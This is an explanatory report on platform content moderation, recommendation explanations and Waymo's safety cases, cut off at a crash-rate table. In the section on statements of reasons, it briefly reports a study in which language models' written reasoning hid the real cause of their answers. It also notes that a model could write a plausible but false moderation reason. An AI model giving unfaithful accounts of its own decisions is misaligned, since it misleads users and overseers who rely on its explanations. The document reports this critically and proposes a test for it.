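In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) asked trained experts, crowdworkers and the language model GPT-4-Turbo to label the same 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. For each video, the model received 14 frames, the thumbnail and the accompanying text. In a related paper, they and a colleague treated the experts' labels as correct and found that the model outperformed the crowdworkers.

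Crowdworkers are a weak comparison for Meta's reviewers, who are trained in its rules. In 2025 the advertising technology company Zefr compared trained moderators with six language models on 1,500 videos. The moderators scored 0.98 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best models scored 0.91. But the moderators cost about 35 times as much as one of those models.

Newer models may do better, but the results Pinterest published in 2026 were mixed, and some models missed more violations than a single trained reviewer. None of these tests used Meta's policies or its mix of posts, so they can't show how well a model would replace Meta's reviewers.

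### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Suppose Meta removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 1,000 of the removals and Meta reverses 600. The reversal rate is 60 per cent, but the error rate is 5 per cent. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and many people whose posts were wrongly removed never appeal. Experts could estimate the error rate by rechecking 1,000 removals chosen at random, which would give about 5 per cent, plus or minus 1.4 points.

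The next table shows how much the ratios depend on the choice of denominator. They are calculated from Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, and are approximate because some complaints and restored posts relate to earlier periods.

| Policy | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints | Restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 4 | 27 | 1.0 |
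| Nudity and sexual activity | 14 | 55 | 7.6 |
| Bullying and harassment | 23 | 17 | 4.0 |
| Hateful conduct | 21 | 12 | 2.5 |
| All removals | 9 | 35 | 3.3 |

People who appealed after Facebook removed their posts as spam were more than twice as likely to win as those who appealed after it removed their posts as hateful. Yet Facebook restored a smaller share of all the posts it removed as spam than of all those it removed as hateful. Even the last column is not an error rate because, as Meta notes, some restored content was not removed by mistake and some mistakes are never corrected.

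Meta answered half of users' complaints about its decisions within 0.9 hours. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding such complaints solely by automated means, but Meta does not report how many a person examined. Auditors have found problems with complaint handling at many platforms. According to KPMG, it was one of the duties that drew the most negative conclusions in 2025.

### Outside dispute bodies

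A user in the EU who is dissatisfied with the answer can go to a dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, from April 2025 to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. It disagreed with 52 per cent of decisions to remove a post and 63 per cent of decisions to leave one up.

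Like other appeal rates, these percentages don't come from a representative sample of decisions. Many cases came from campaign groups that look for content they believe breaks the rules. The Slovak group digiQ, for example, submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, and the centre overturned 84 per cent of the decisions it could review. This is good evidence that platforms miss clear violations in Slovak, but it doesn't show that they wrongly leave up 84 per cent of the hateful posts people report.

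When people objected that Facebook had left up a post they had reported, it removed the post about 10 per cent of the time, according to its own figures. The centre disagreed with Facebook in 55 per cent of the similar cases it reviewed. Perhaps the stronger cases reached the centre, or perhaps Facebook wrongly rejected many complaints. The centre could find out by judging a random sample of the complaints Facebook had rejected.

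In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these cases as mistakes would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 per cent, although nobody had examined the content. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

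The centre's decisions took 65 days on average. They do not bind the platforms, so a user who wins may still not get their account back. Facebook implemented 32 per cent of the 491 decisions it received from all dispute bodies in the first half of 2025.

Since 2026, platforms have had to use a common template for their transparency reports. The European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make. The template does not make appeal rates comparable, because one platform's complaint form may be much easier to find than another's.

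### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board chooses a small number of cases that raise wider questions, such as whether a rule is clear enough. Meta funds the Board through a trust and must follow its decisions on individual posts, unless that would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are not binding. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them, and it says it has committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80 per cent. That figure is weak evidence of how much has changed, because it includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to explore.

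The Oversight Board is better at finding faulty rules than at measuring how often Meta makes mistakes. Its members deliberately choose unusual cases, and even a few hundred decisions a year would be tiny compared with Facebook's millions of removals. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board recently agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. That review could help with disputes over disabled accounts, the cases in which dispute bodies have obtained the least information.

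### Where human review fails

Meta's reviewers have little time for each item. In 2020, Paul Barrett of New York University reported that Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators reviewed about three million items a day. That is 200 each, or less than two and a half minutes per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Many posts need only seconds, but a long video or an argument full of local references may take much longer. Barrett also cited Mark Zuckerberg's admission that reviewers made the wrong decision more than 10% of the time.

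Reviewers may also trust the software too much. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Moderators who see a classifier's result may well be swayed in the same way. A platform can reduce this overreliance by hiding the result until the reviewer has decided. Meta also gives reviewers a tool that highlights slurs, which saves time but could distract them from the rest of a sentence that condemns the slur.

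Language coverage is uneven. In mid-2025, Meta had 635 reviewers for German content from the EU, 23 for Danish, one for Maltese and none for Irish. The overturn rates for automated removals on Facebook also vary:

| Language | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram | Automation overturn rate, Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Slovak | 69 | 9.8% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% |
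| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |

A low rate can mean that the software makes few mistakes, that few people complain, or that Meta seldom corrects the mistakes, so the rate for Slovenian doesn't show that the software works best in that language. The rate also leaves out violations that the software missed, so Slovak can have a fairly low rate even though digiQ found so much hate speech in it. Meta's overall rate for Facebook and Instagram, 4.1 per cent, is lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages. It must therefore include a great deal besides these posts, which makes it a poor guide to how often Meta reverses the automated removal of an ordinary post.

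Moderation work can also cause psychological harm. A former TikTok moderator told Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, that she had to watch terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation and animal abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over psychological harm. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and the contractors involved. Because these moderators were all part of a lawsuit, the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators, but it does show the harm can be severe and widespread in a single workplace.

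### Cross-check: a separate system for prominent accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gives extra review to posts by listed politicians, celebrities, businesses and news outlets. When Meta finds that one of these posts breaks a rule, it may leave the post up until more senior staff have looked at it.

A sensible reason for this is that wrongly removing a newspaper's report on a massacre deprives far more people of information than removing the same report from an account with 50 followers. But prominent accounts also do more damage when they break the rules. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published, 56 million people saw the pictures before Facebook took them down.

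The Oversight Board published its opinion on Meta's cross-check programme in December 2022. It found that reviews took more than five days on average, by which time a post has usually reached most of its audience. It also concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business interests than to protect human rights, which Meta had claimed was its purpose. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions.

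The Board recommended that Meta separate accounts it lists for commercial reasons from those it lists to protect public debate, and that it not give accounts extra protection for fame alone. It also wanted Meta to hide severe violations during the extra review. Hiding these posts would remove most of the danger and still leave time to correct a mistake. Meta accepted many of the recommendations at least in part. It could show whether hiding posts works by publishing how many views listed accounts' violating posts receive between the first finding of a violation and the final decision.

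### Fewer automated removals in 2025

In January 2025, Meta said that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. It decided to focus its automated searches on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for someone to report a post. It also required more confidence before its software removed anything.

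Meta later said that mistakes had fallen, and that it had removed less than 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. It put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of all content, which is different from the share of removals that were wrong. If Meta removed exactly 1 per cent of content and wrongly removed 0.1 per cent, one removal in ten would be a mistake.

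A platform can also reduce wrongful removals by removing less, but it will then miss more violations. Readers therefore have to consider the figures on mistakes together with the prevalence of violating content, and compare periods in which the same rules applied. The figures can also obscure a short rise in mistakes. In late 2025, for example, a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period.

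Meta also began to automate its reviews of products before launch. Internal documents that the American broadcaster NPR obtained in May 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of privacy and social risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. But someone first has to recognise that a risk is complex. A questionnaire would have identified the risk in Facebook's 2018 ranking change only if it had asked how publishers would respond when the ranking rewarded comments more.

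### Replacing reviewers with language models

In 2020, Facebook told reporters, including VentureBeat, that all types of violation still received substantial human review. By June 2026, the company said AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline exaggerates the plan, because the 90 per cent refers to the review workload for certain kinds of content, not to staff, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

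Meta's cuts include reviews by outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one company that has supplied moderators. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in August.

TikTok has moved in the same direction. Elton reports that it announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. It made further cuts in Asia and Europe in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* that the company announced the next month that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, including those of moderators. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan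 sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere rather than automating it.

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated detection. Human reviewers can contribute more to safety than the remaining share of under 3 per cent suggests, because those videos probably include many of the hardest cases, and reviewers' decisions can also train the software and reveal its mistakes.

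Language models have several strong advantages over human reviewers. They can judge a post in seconds, whereas a video that waits nine hours for human review may already have caused harm. They can also apply a revised rule everywhere at once and spare people from watching abuse. Meta (2026) says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It also reports that, in early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

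Meta has not published the sample sizes or the underlying error rates. It gives a result for sexual solicitation but no comparable one for bullying or hateful conduct, where context matters more. A system that can process a language may still make mistakes about slang and cultural nuance. Meta says the systems can adapt to both, but it gives no results by language.

A model that reviews appeals against its own decisions may also repeat its mistakes. If two human reviewers are each wrong about 10 per cent of posts and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 per cent, so an appeal to the second would correct nine in ten of the first's mistakes. If the same model makes the first decision and reviews the appeal, it may correct almost none. Meta plans to keep people involved in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.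 Appeals about single posts need independent review too, because losing one can lead to a strike against an account.

Quality control needs far fewer people than moderation. Suppose Meta checked 1,000 random decisions every quarter for each of 20 policies in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At 200 items a day, 37 people could label all 480,000 decisions in 65 working days, or 74 people if two of them labeled each decision. A company could therefore replace most of its moderators with software and still measure how well the software works. But it would have to keep at least two qualified people for each language, and in mid-2025 Meta did not have that many for Maltese or Irish.

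## How TikTok explains its recommendations, and whether the explanations are true

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) reports a test of the explanations that TikTok attaches to videos in the For You feed. One account in the test had never posted a comment, yet TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account.

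In December 2022, TikTok announced labels that explain why a video appears in a user's For You feed (*Learn why a video is recommended For You*). To see the explanation, the user opens the video's share panel and taps a question mark called "Why this video". The possible reasons included what the user had watched, liked, shared, commented on or searched for, which accounts they followed, and whether the video was recent or popular in their region. TikTok promised to make the explanations more detailed over time.

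### What the researchers tested

Mousavi and colleagues used sock puppets, so they knew everything each account had done. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), Mousavi's team compared accounts that never engaged with videos with accounts that liked, shared or followed. The team then checked each label against the account's behaviour and the video's metadata.

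Many labels did not match what the accounts had done, and others were too general to be useful. TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why TikTok chose this video over thousands of others that are popular there.

The study is strong evidence that TikTok's labels could be false, because "you commented" cannot be true of an account that never commented. It is weaker evidence of how often they are false, because Mousavi and colleagues give the 34 per cent figure for "an account", which may be an extreme case, and because bots do not behave like ordinary users. The error rate for real people would also be much harder to measure, since someone who comments every day would find the same label believable even if TikTok had attached it for no good reason.

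It is unclear whether the labels have improved, or whether all users still have them. Solarova and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the explanation features had disappeared since the original study. But TikTok says in its *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, that users can still open "Why this video". Perhaps TikTok kept the feature in its app and dropped it from the website, where researchers often run their bots. Mosnar and colleagues repeated several older TikTok audits in early 2025, but they studied what drives the recommendations, not whether the labels are accurate.

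### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it reports what actually caused the output. In 2020 the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to evaluate the two separately, because people can't judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation sounds. In a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as real ones.

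An unfaithful label can also mislead people who want to change their feeds. Suppose a teenager wants fewer videos about sadness, and TikTok tells her she gets them because she commented on similar ones, so she stops commenting. If the real cause was how long she watched, her feed will stay the same, and she may conclude that she can't change it.

TikTok says it ranks videos by a score that estimates how likely the user is to interact with them. A faithful label would therefore have to identify what raised the score. Sometimes the user's own behaviour contributes little to the score. When TikTok tests a new video on a small group, for example, the honest explanation might be "We are testing this video". *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere et al., 2024) found that users' interests and interactions explained only about 30 to 50 per cent of the videos in their feeds. The true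 share could be higher, because the study used a limited set of features to decide which videos were related. But if the estimate is roughly right, a label that cites the user's past behaviour would be wrong for at least half of all videos.

Vombatkere and colleagues suggest more specific explanations, such as telling users that they liked 20 videos with the hashtag #sports. Users could check the count against their own history. Even if the count was correct, the explanation would be unfaithful if the likes had not affected the recommendation.

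### Changing the stated cause

The most direct test of a label that explains a recommendation is to change the stated cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the recommendation changes. TikTok could do this by deleting part of a user's history from a copy of the data and recalculating the video's score.

| History used for the prediction | Score | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.62 | Yes |
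| Without comments | 0.60 | Yes |
| Without likes | 0.50 | Yes |
| Without watch time | 0.48 | Yes |
| Without comments and likes | 0.48 | Yes |
| Without comments and watch time | 0.46 | Yes |
| Without likes and watch time | 0.36 | No |

The label "You commented on similar videos" would be unfaithful in this case, because comments never change the outcome. Likes and watch time both matter, but either is enough to produce the outcome, so a test that removed only one at a time would show no change and wrongly rule out both as causes. The faithful label is "You watched and liked similar videos".

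Outsiders can't rerun TikTok's model, but they can compare pairs of accounts. Mosnar and colleagues simultaneously ran two bots that differed in one respect, such as whether they liked videos on a chosen topic. In the basic setup, each bot went through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart. The team also ran pairs of identical bots to find out how much two feeds differ by chance.

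The same design would work for comments. Suppose both accounts watch cooking videos for equally long, but only one comments on them, and that identical accounts often differ by 25 cooking videos out of 1,000. If the commenting account gets 180 and the other gets 170, there is no sign that commenting matters. If the commenting account gets 300, commenting probably matters, and the label could be true. The test would still show only an average effect, not the cause of any particular recommendation.

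A test can also fail to show an effect because TikTok did not count the test accounts' likes or follows. Mosnar and colleagues used data protection law to request the records TikTok held on their bots, and found that TikTok may have ignored some of these actions. Following someone through the website did not seem to work even for accounts that were not bots. A researcher who did not check such records might wrongly conclude that likes have no effect on recommendations.

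Audit results also go out of date. An earlier study found that following an account had the strongest effect on the feed, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. They warn that findings from a single audit often hold only for a short time. Their replication took about nine person-months.

### Different explanations for different people

| Audience | Explanation | What they can use it for |
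|---|---|---|
| Users | Labels on videos and a list of the main ranking factors | Changing their behaviour or settings |
| People whose posts are restricted | Statement of reasons | Correcting the post or appealing |
| Engineers | Feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score | Finding faults in the model |
| Auditors, researchers and the public | System descriptions and published code | Checking the company's account of its system |

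Feature attributions are the most detailed of these, but they can be unfaithful too. In the cooking example, the comments contribute 0.02 to the score, the likes 0.12 and the watch time 0.14. These contributions are easy to calculate because the example adds them up, but in a real model, a like may matter more for a user who also watches to the end. SHAP, a widely used method, handles this by averaging an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

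In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several attribution methods for image classifiers by scrambling the classifiers' learned parameters. A faithful attribution should have changed completely, since the model no longer worked, but some methods produced nearly the same picture as before. Engineers who relied on those methods could have been studying explanations that had little to do with their model.

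### The main ranking factors

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The Act does not require a label on each recommended video, although Article 26 requires platforms to make information about targeting available from each advertisement.

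In its March 2026 report, TikTok groups the factors into user interactions, information about the content, and information about the user, such as language and location. It says time spent watching generally counts more than other factors for many users. This agrees with what Mosnar and colleagues found, but their finding is weaker evidence than it seems because their bots' likes and follows may not have counted. TikTok gives no numbers and says the importance of a factor can change, so its description would be hard to disprove.

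TikTok explains other parts of the app less fully. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) examines the search terms that TikTok suggests to users, including while they watch videos. TikTok told creators that these suggestions depend partly on comments under a video and on what other people search for after watching it. The paper argues that Article 27 probably covers the suggestions and that TikTok's documentation falls short of its requirements. No court has settled this question, but the gap in documentation matters for safety because a suggested search can lead someone from a permitted video to much worse material.

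### Statements of reasons

Article 17 requires a platform to tell users why it removed their post, limited its reach or suspended their account. The statement must describe the restriction, disclose any use of automation, and identify whether the platform considers the content illegal or a breach of its own terms (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*). It must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but no official benchmark defines how precise that is (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026, *Towards More Granular Reasoning*).

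Explanations are especially important when TikTok reduces a video's reach, because a creator will notice a deleted video but may assume that a sudden drop in viewers is due to lack of interest. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed 218,163 videos posted in the EU under its misinformation policy and made 298,007 ineligible for the For You feed.

Suppose TikTok restricts the diet video from the beginning of this reference. The creator would learn almost nothing from the notice "Your video violated our Community Guidelines." She would know what to change if the notice were "Your video recommends eating 500 calories a day, which our rule on disordered eating does not allow in the For You feed." If she had actually been warning people against such a diet, she would also know what to say in an appeal.

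But even a specific statement may not give the real reason for a decision. A classifier might flag the video because of a hashtag, and a language model might then write a plausible reason about calories. In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but a platform that uses a newer one to write its statements should run the same kind of test. It could remove the cited sentence from the post and check whether the decision changes.

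### What the Transparency Database contains

Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies within the database and between it and the platforms' own transparency reports, with X having the most.

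The database contains little information about illegal content. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) estimated that more than 99.8 per cent of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. This is practical for platforms because one set of terms can apply everywhere, while laws differ between EU countries. But if a platform removes a death threat under its terms, the database records it as a breach of contract, even if it was also a crime.

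Ranucci and colleagues sometimes treat this 99.8 per cent as the share of statements that use a catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". But the database records the ground for a decision separately from its category, so a platform can cite its terms and still classify a post as violence. The studies they review do find many statements uninformative. Platforms rarely fill in the optional fields, their written explanations are often formulaic, and in one analysis nearly half of the platforms provided nothing meaningful beyond the mandatory category.

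The database's design may be partly to blame. Ranucci and colleagues note that the catch-all category lists nudity and age restrictions among its examples, although more specific categories cover closely related material. Anything that breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a company can choose the vaguest category without saying anything false.

They also used a language model to match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the database's categories. The model assigned the catch-all more often than any other category, which can't be explained by a wish to avoid legal risk. This result is weak because, on a sample of 75 passages, only about 30 per cent of the specific categories the model assigned matched the choices of a single human annotator, who had no legal training. The overlap in the official list of categories is much better evidence.

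The EU has since introduced common reporting rules. Trujillo and Cresci, with Benedetta Tessa, checked the results in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). All eight platforms still had significant problems following the instructions, and they appeared to interpret some of their duties differently. As a hypothetical example, if one platform records deleting an account with 500 posts as one decision and another records it as 501, the second will seem far stricter. A shared form prevents such differences only if platforms also count decisions the same way.

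A user may have received a good explanation even if the database record is poor. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assesses only the database versions of 25 real statements, one per platform, not the notices the platforms sent to users. Researchers could ask users to donate the original notices and compare them with the database records. To judge whether the reasons were true, they would also need the restricted posts, which the database omits for privacy.

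### What X's code explains

X has gone further than most platforms by publishing ranking code. It released a first version in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Readers soon found labels in the code that marked whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them. Outsiders could see from the code that the labels existed, but they had to rely largely on the company to explain how it used them.

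The code for X's current system, first published in January 2026, shows less about why a user is recommended a particular post than its length suggests. The older system used many features that engineers had designed and named, so a reader could at least see what it took into account. X says the new system has no such features. A large model learns from each user's history which posts to favour, and stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. X has released a miniature model but not the parameters of the full one.

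These parameters differ from the weights that X assigns to likes, replies and reports. An outsider can see how much a 5 per cent chance of a reply adds to a post's score, but would need the full model and the user's data to find out why X predicted 5 per cent.

Even the published weights are informative only if X uses them. The next table uses the same two posts as the first section, where post B got more replies but also more reports. Only the weight on replies changes.

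| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as in the published code | 0.167 | 0.193 | Post B |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.093 | Post A |

Post A ranks first at any weight below about 4.1. If X were testing a weight of 3 on some of its users, an explanation based on the published code would be wrong for their feeds. A platform can change such settings without changing the rest of the code.

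An auditor with access to X could check whether the published code describes the live system by taking a random sample of recommendations from the company's logs, running them through the code with the full model, and comparing the scores with those X recorded. If they matched, the public would have good reason to believe that it does, and the code would be much stronger evidence, even if X kept the model and users' data private.

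### Are explanations evidence of safety?

Supporters of explanations can argue that they help people correct mistakes and find wider problems. A creator who knows which rule her video is said to have broken can help correct a moderator's mistake, and engineers who know what raised a post's score can trace the cause of a wider problem. In the earlier example of Facebook's 2018 ranking, comments supplied 78 per cent of the score of a post mocking an ethnic group. If Facebook had recorded the largest contribution to each post's score and found the same pattern across thousands of hostile posts, it would have known which weight to change.

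Explanations can also do harm. Explaining precisely why a filter caught one spam message can help the spammer rewrite the next. A label such as "You watched videos about depression" could reveal something private to anyone looking over the user's shoulder. These risks justify giving engineers and auditors more detail than the public, but they don't justify giving users false explanations.

The main objection is that an explanation of one recommendation doesn't show what a person sees over months. In the simple model of TikTok's feed from an earlier section, sad videos grow from 1 to 56 per cent of a user's feed in a week because she watches them for longer. Suppose she sees 100 videos a day and TikTok correctly labels each sad one "You watched similar videos". An auditor would find one such label on the first day and 56 on the last, all of them true, even though the feed had become more dangerous.

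TikTok could get more safety information from the same labels by counting them for each user. If it found that one topic filled more than a quarter of a teenager's feed, and that most of those recommendations depended on watch time, it would have a warning and a likely cause. It could then reduce the influence of watch time for that topic and measure whether her feed changed. This would work only if the labels gave the real reasons for the recommendations. If they attributed recommendations to comments she had never written, TikTok would adjust the wrong signal.

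## How Waymo argues that its cars are safe, and how feeds compare

Each practice described so far, from prevalence estimates to audits, supports only part of the claim that a feed is safe. A safety case combines many kinds of evidence into one argument. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published much of its method for building one.

### Claim, argument and evidence

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo applies this definition.

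Waymo's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances, so Waymo is not claiming that its cars will never hurt anyone. Waymo still has to decide how much risk people should accept, which no test can determine.

Waymo divides this claim into smaller ones about three types of hazard: faults in the vehicle's hardware and computing, dangerous driving, and problems in running the service, such as poor advice from remote staff. For each type, it sets acceptance criteria and gathers evidence that the service meets them. Here is an invented and much simplified extract.

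| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The taxi service poses no unreasonable risk |
| Operating conditions | Mapped streets and freeways in Phoenix, no dense fog, at most 2 million miles a month |
| Supporting claim | The cars stay out of closed freeway lanes |
| Evidence | Results from 5,000 simulated lane closures and 300 on a test track |
| Assumption | The test closures resemble those that road crews set up |

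If road crews place their cones differently from the testers, the supporting claim could be false even if every test result is accurate. Writing down the assumption that the placements match lets a reviewer check it.

A company that already believes its product is safe may collect only favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has described. Waymo therefore has the safety case written by safety experts who did not develop the methods it describes, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work for the company. The 2023 paper also describes Waymo's method but does not include the safety case itself, so readers cannot trace the argument to its evidence.

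### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo checks each new release against. Some cover engineering processes, such as cybersecurity and the tracking of known faults. Others cover driving, including obeying traffic rules, behaving safely around pedestrians and cyclists, and not blocking traffic.

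One criterion is predicted collision risk. Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the new release would have, at each level of severity, and compares the result with a benchmark for human drivers. The estimate combines real collisions with simulations of what could have happened in near misses. Waymo needs the simulations because serious crashes are rare. On the streets where it operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. To be 95 per cent confident from driving data alone that a release has a lower rate, Waymo would have to drive it about 14 million miles with no such crash.

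For collision avoidance, Waymo uses a stricter benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause, such as a car running a red light, and compares its software's performance with the model's. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for poor performance around cyclists, for example.

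Another criterion covers situations that could cause severe injuries. Waymo checks how many of the foreseeable ones its tests include, how the car performs in them, and how often its staff still discover new ones. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, shows why the rate of discovery is useful. Suppose testers record 2,000 dangerous situations, and ten of them are each the only example of their type. The chance that the next one will be of a new type is then about 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. This estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same, so examples collected on city streets would be of little use for estimating the chance on freeways.

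The last criterion, field safety, applies after release. Staff monitor the cars for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service.

A Safety Board makes the final decision, on the recommendation of a committee of senior managers. The Board also decides in which cities and weather to release the software, how quickly, and for how many miles. If Waymo thought a release might cause up to 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, a limit of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number of crashes to at most 0.1 while Waymo collected more data.

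Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, writing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing the results, but outsiders cannot check how demanding the targets are or how narrowly a release met them. The board also combines the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is therefore almost as hard for outsiders to test as TikTok's "Medium".

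### What the outside auditor examined

In 2025 the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed its policies for writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors found that the programme met an industry guide to assessing safety cases and the international standard ISO 15026-2. In a separate audit, they spent several days observing the remote staff who advise the cars.

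The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows a recognised process for building its safety case. However, Waymo's announcement does not mention any test of how the cars drive or check of whether the company's targets were strict enough. The audit has much the same limits as the DSA audits that focused on platforms' procedures.

### Assuring a single machine-learning model

A safety case for a whole car also needs evidence about its parts, many of which are machine-learning models. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for such models called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical classifier that keeps self-harm videos out of a feed.

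| Stage | What developers must justify | Self-harm classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The model's role and the hazards it can contribute to | A missed video could reach a teenager in crisis |
| 2. Requirements | That the model's targets match the system's safety needs | 95 per cent recall keeps exposure below a safe level |
| 3. Data | That the data suit those targets | Examples cover every language, current slang and recovery stories |
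| 4. Model learning | The choice of model and how they trained it | Training penalises missed videos more than false alarms |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on new data | It reaches 95 per cent recall on videos it has never processed |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still works within the whole system | The feed does not replace blocked videos with similar ones |

Under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, developers should trace each safety requirement for a model to a need of the wider system or a possible cause of error. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. Engineers start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider braking distance and how many camera frames the car needs to recognise a sign.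 From these they derive a requirement that the model correctly detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres.

Even this precise target assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If they were, the detector would miss a sign in five given consecutive frames about three times in ten million. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next four as well.

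The self-harm classifier runs into difficulty earlier, at stage 2. Engineers can calculate how far away a car must recognise a stop sign, but nobody knows how many self-harm videos a teenager can safely see, so the 95 per cent in the table is a guess. AMLAS also focuses on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples, which suits the classifier better than a recommender system that keeps learning from its users. Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their main concern.

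In aviation, regulators already require safety cases for air-traffic control.

### Waymo's crash record

After release, Waymo can compare its predictions with real crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the following rates, which count crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
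|---|---|---|---|
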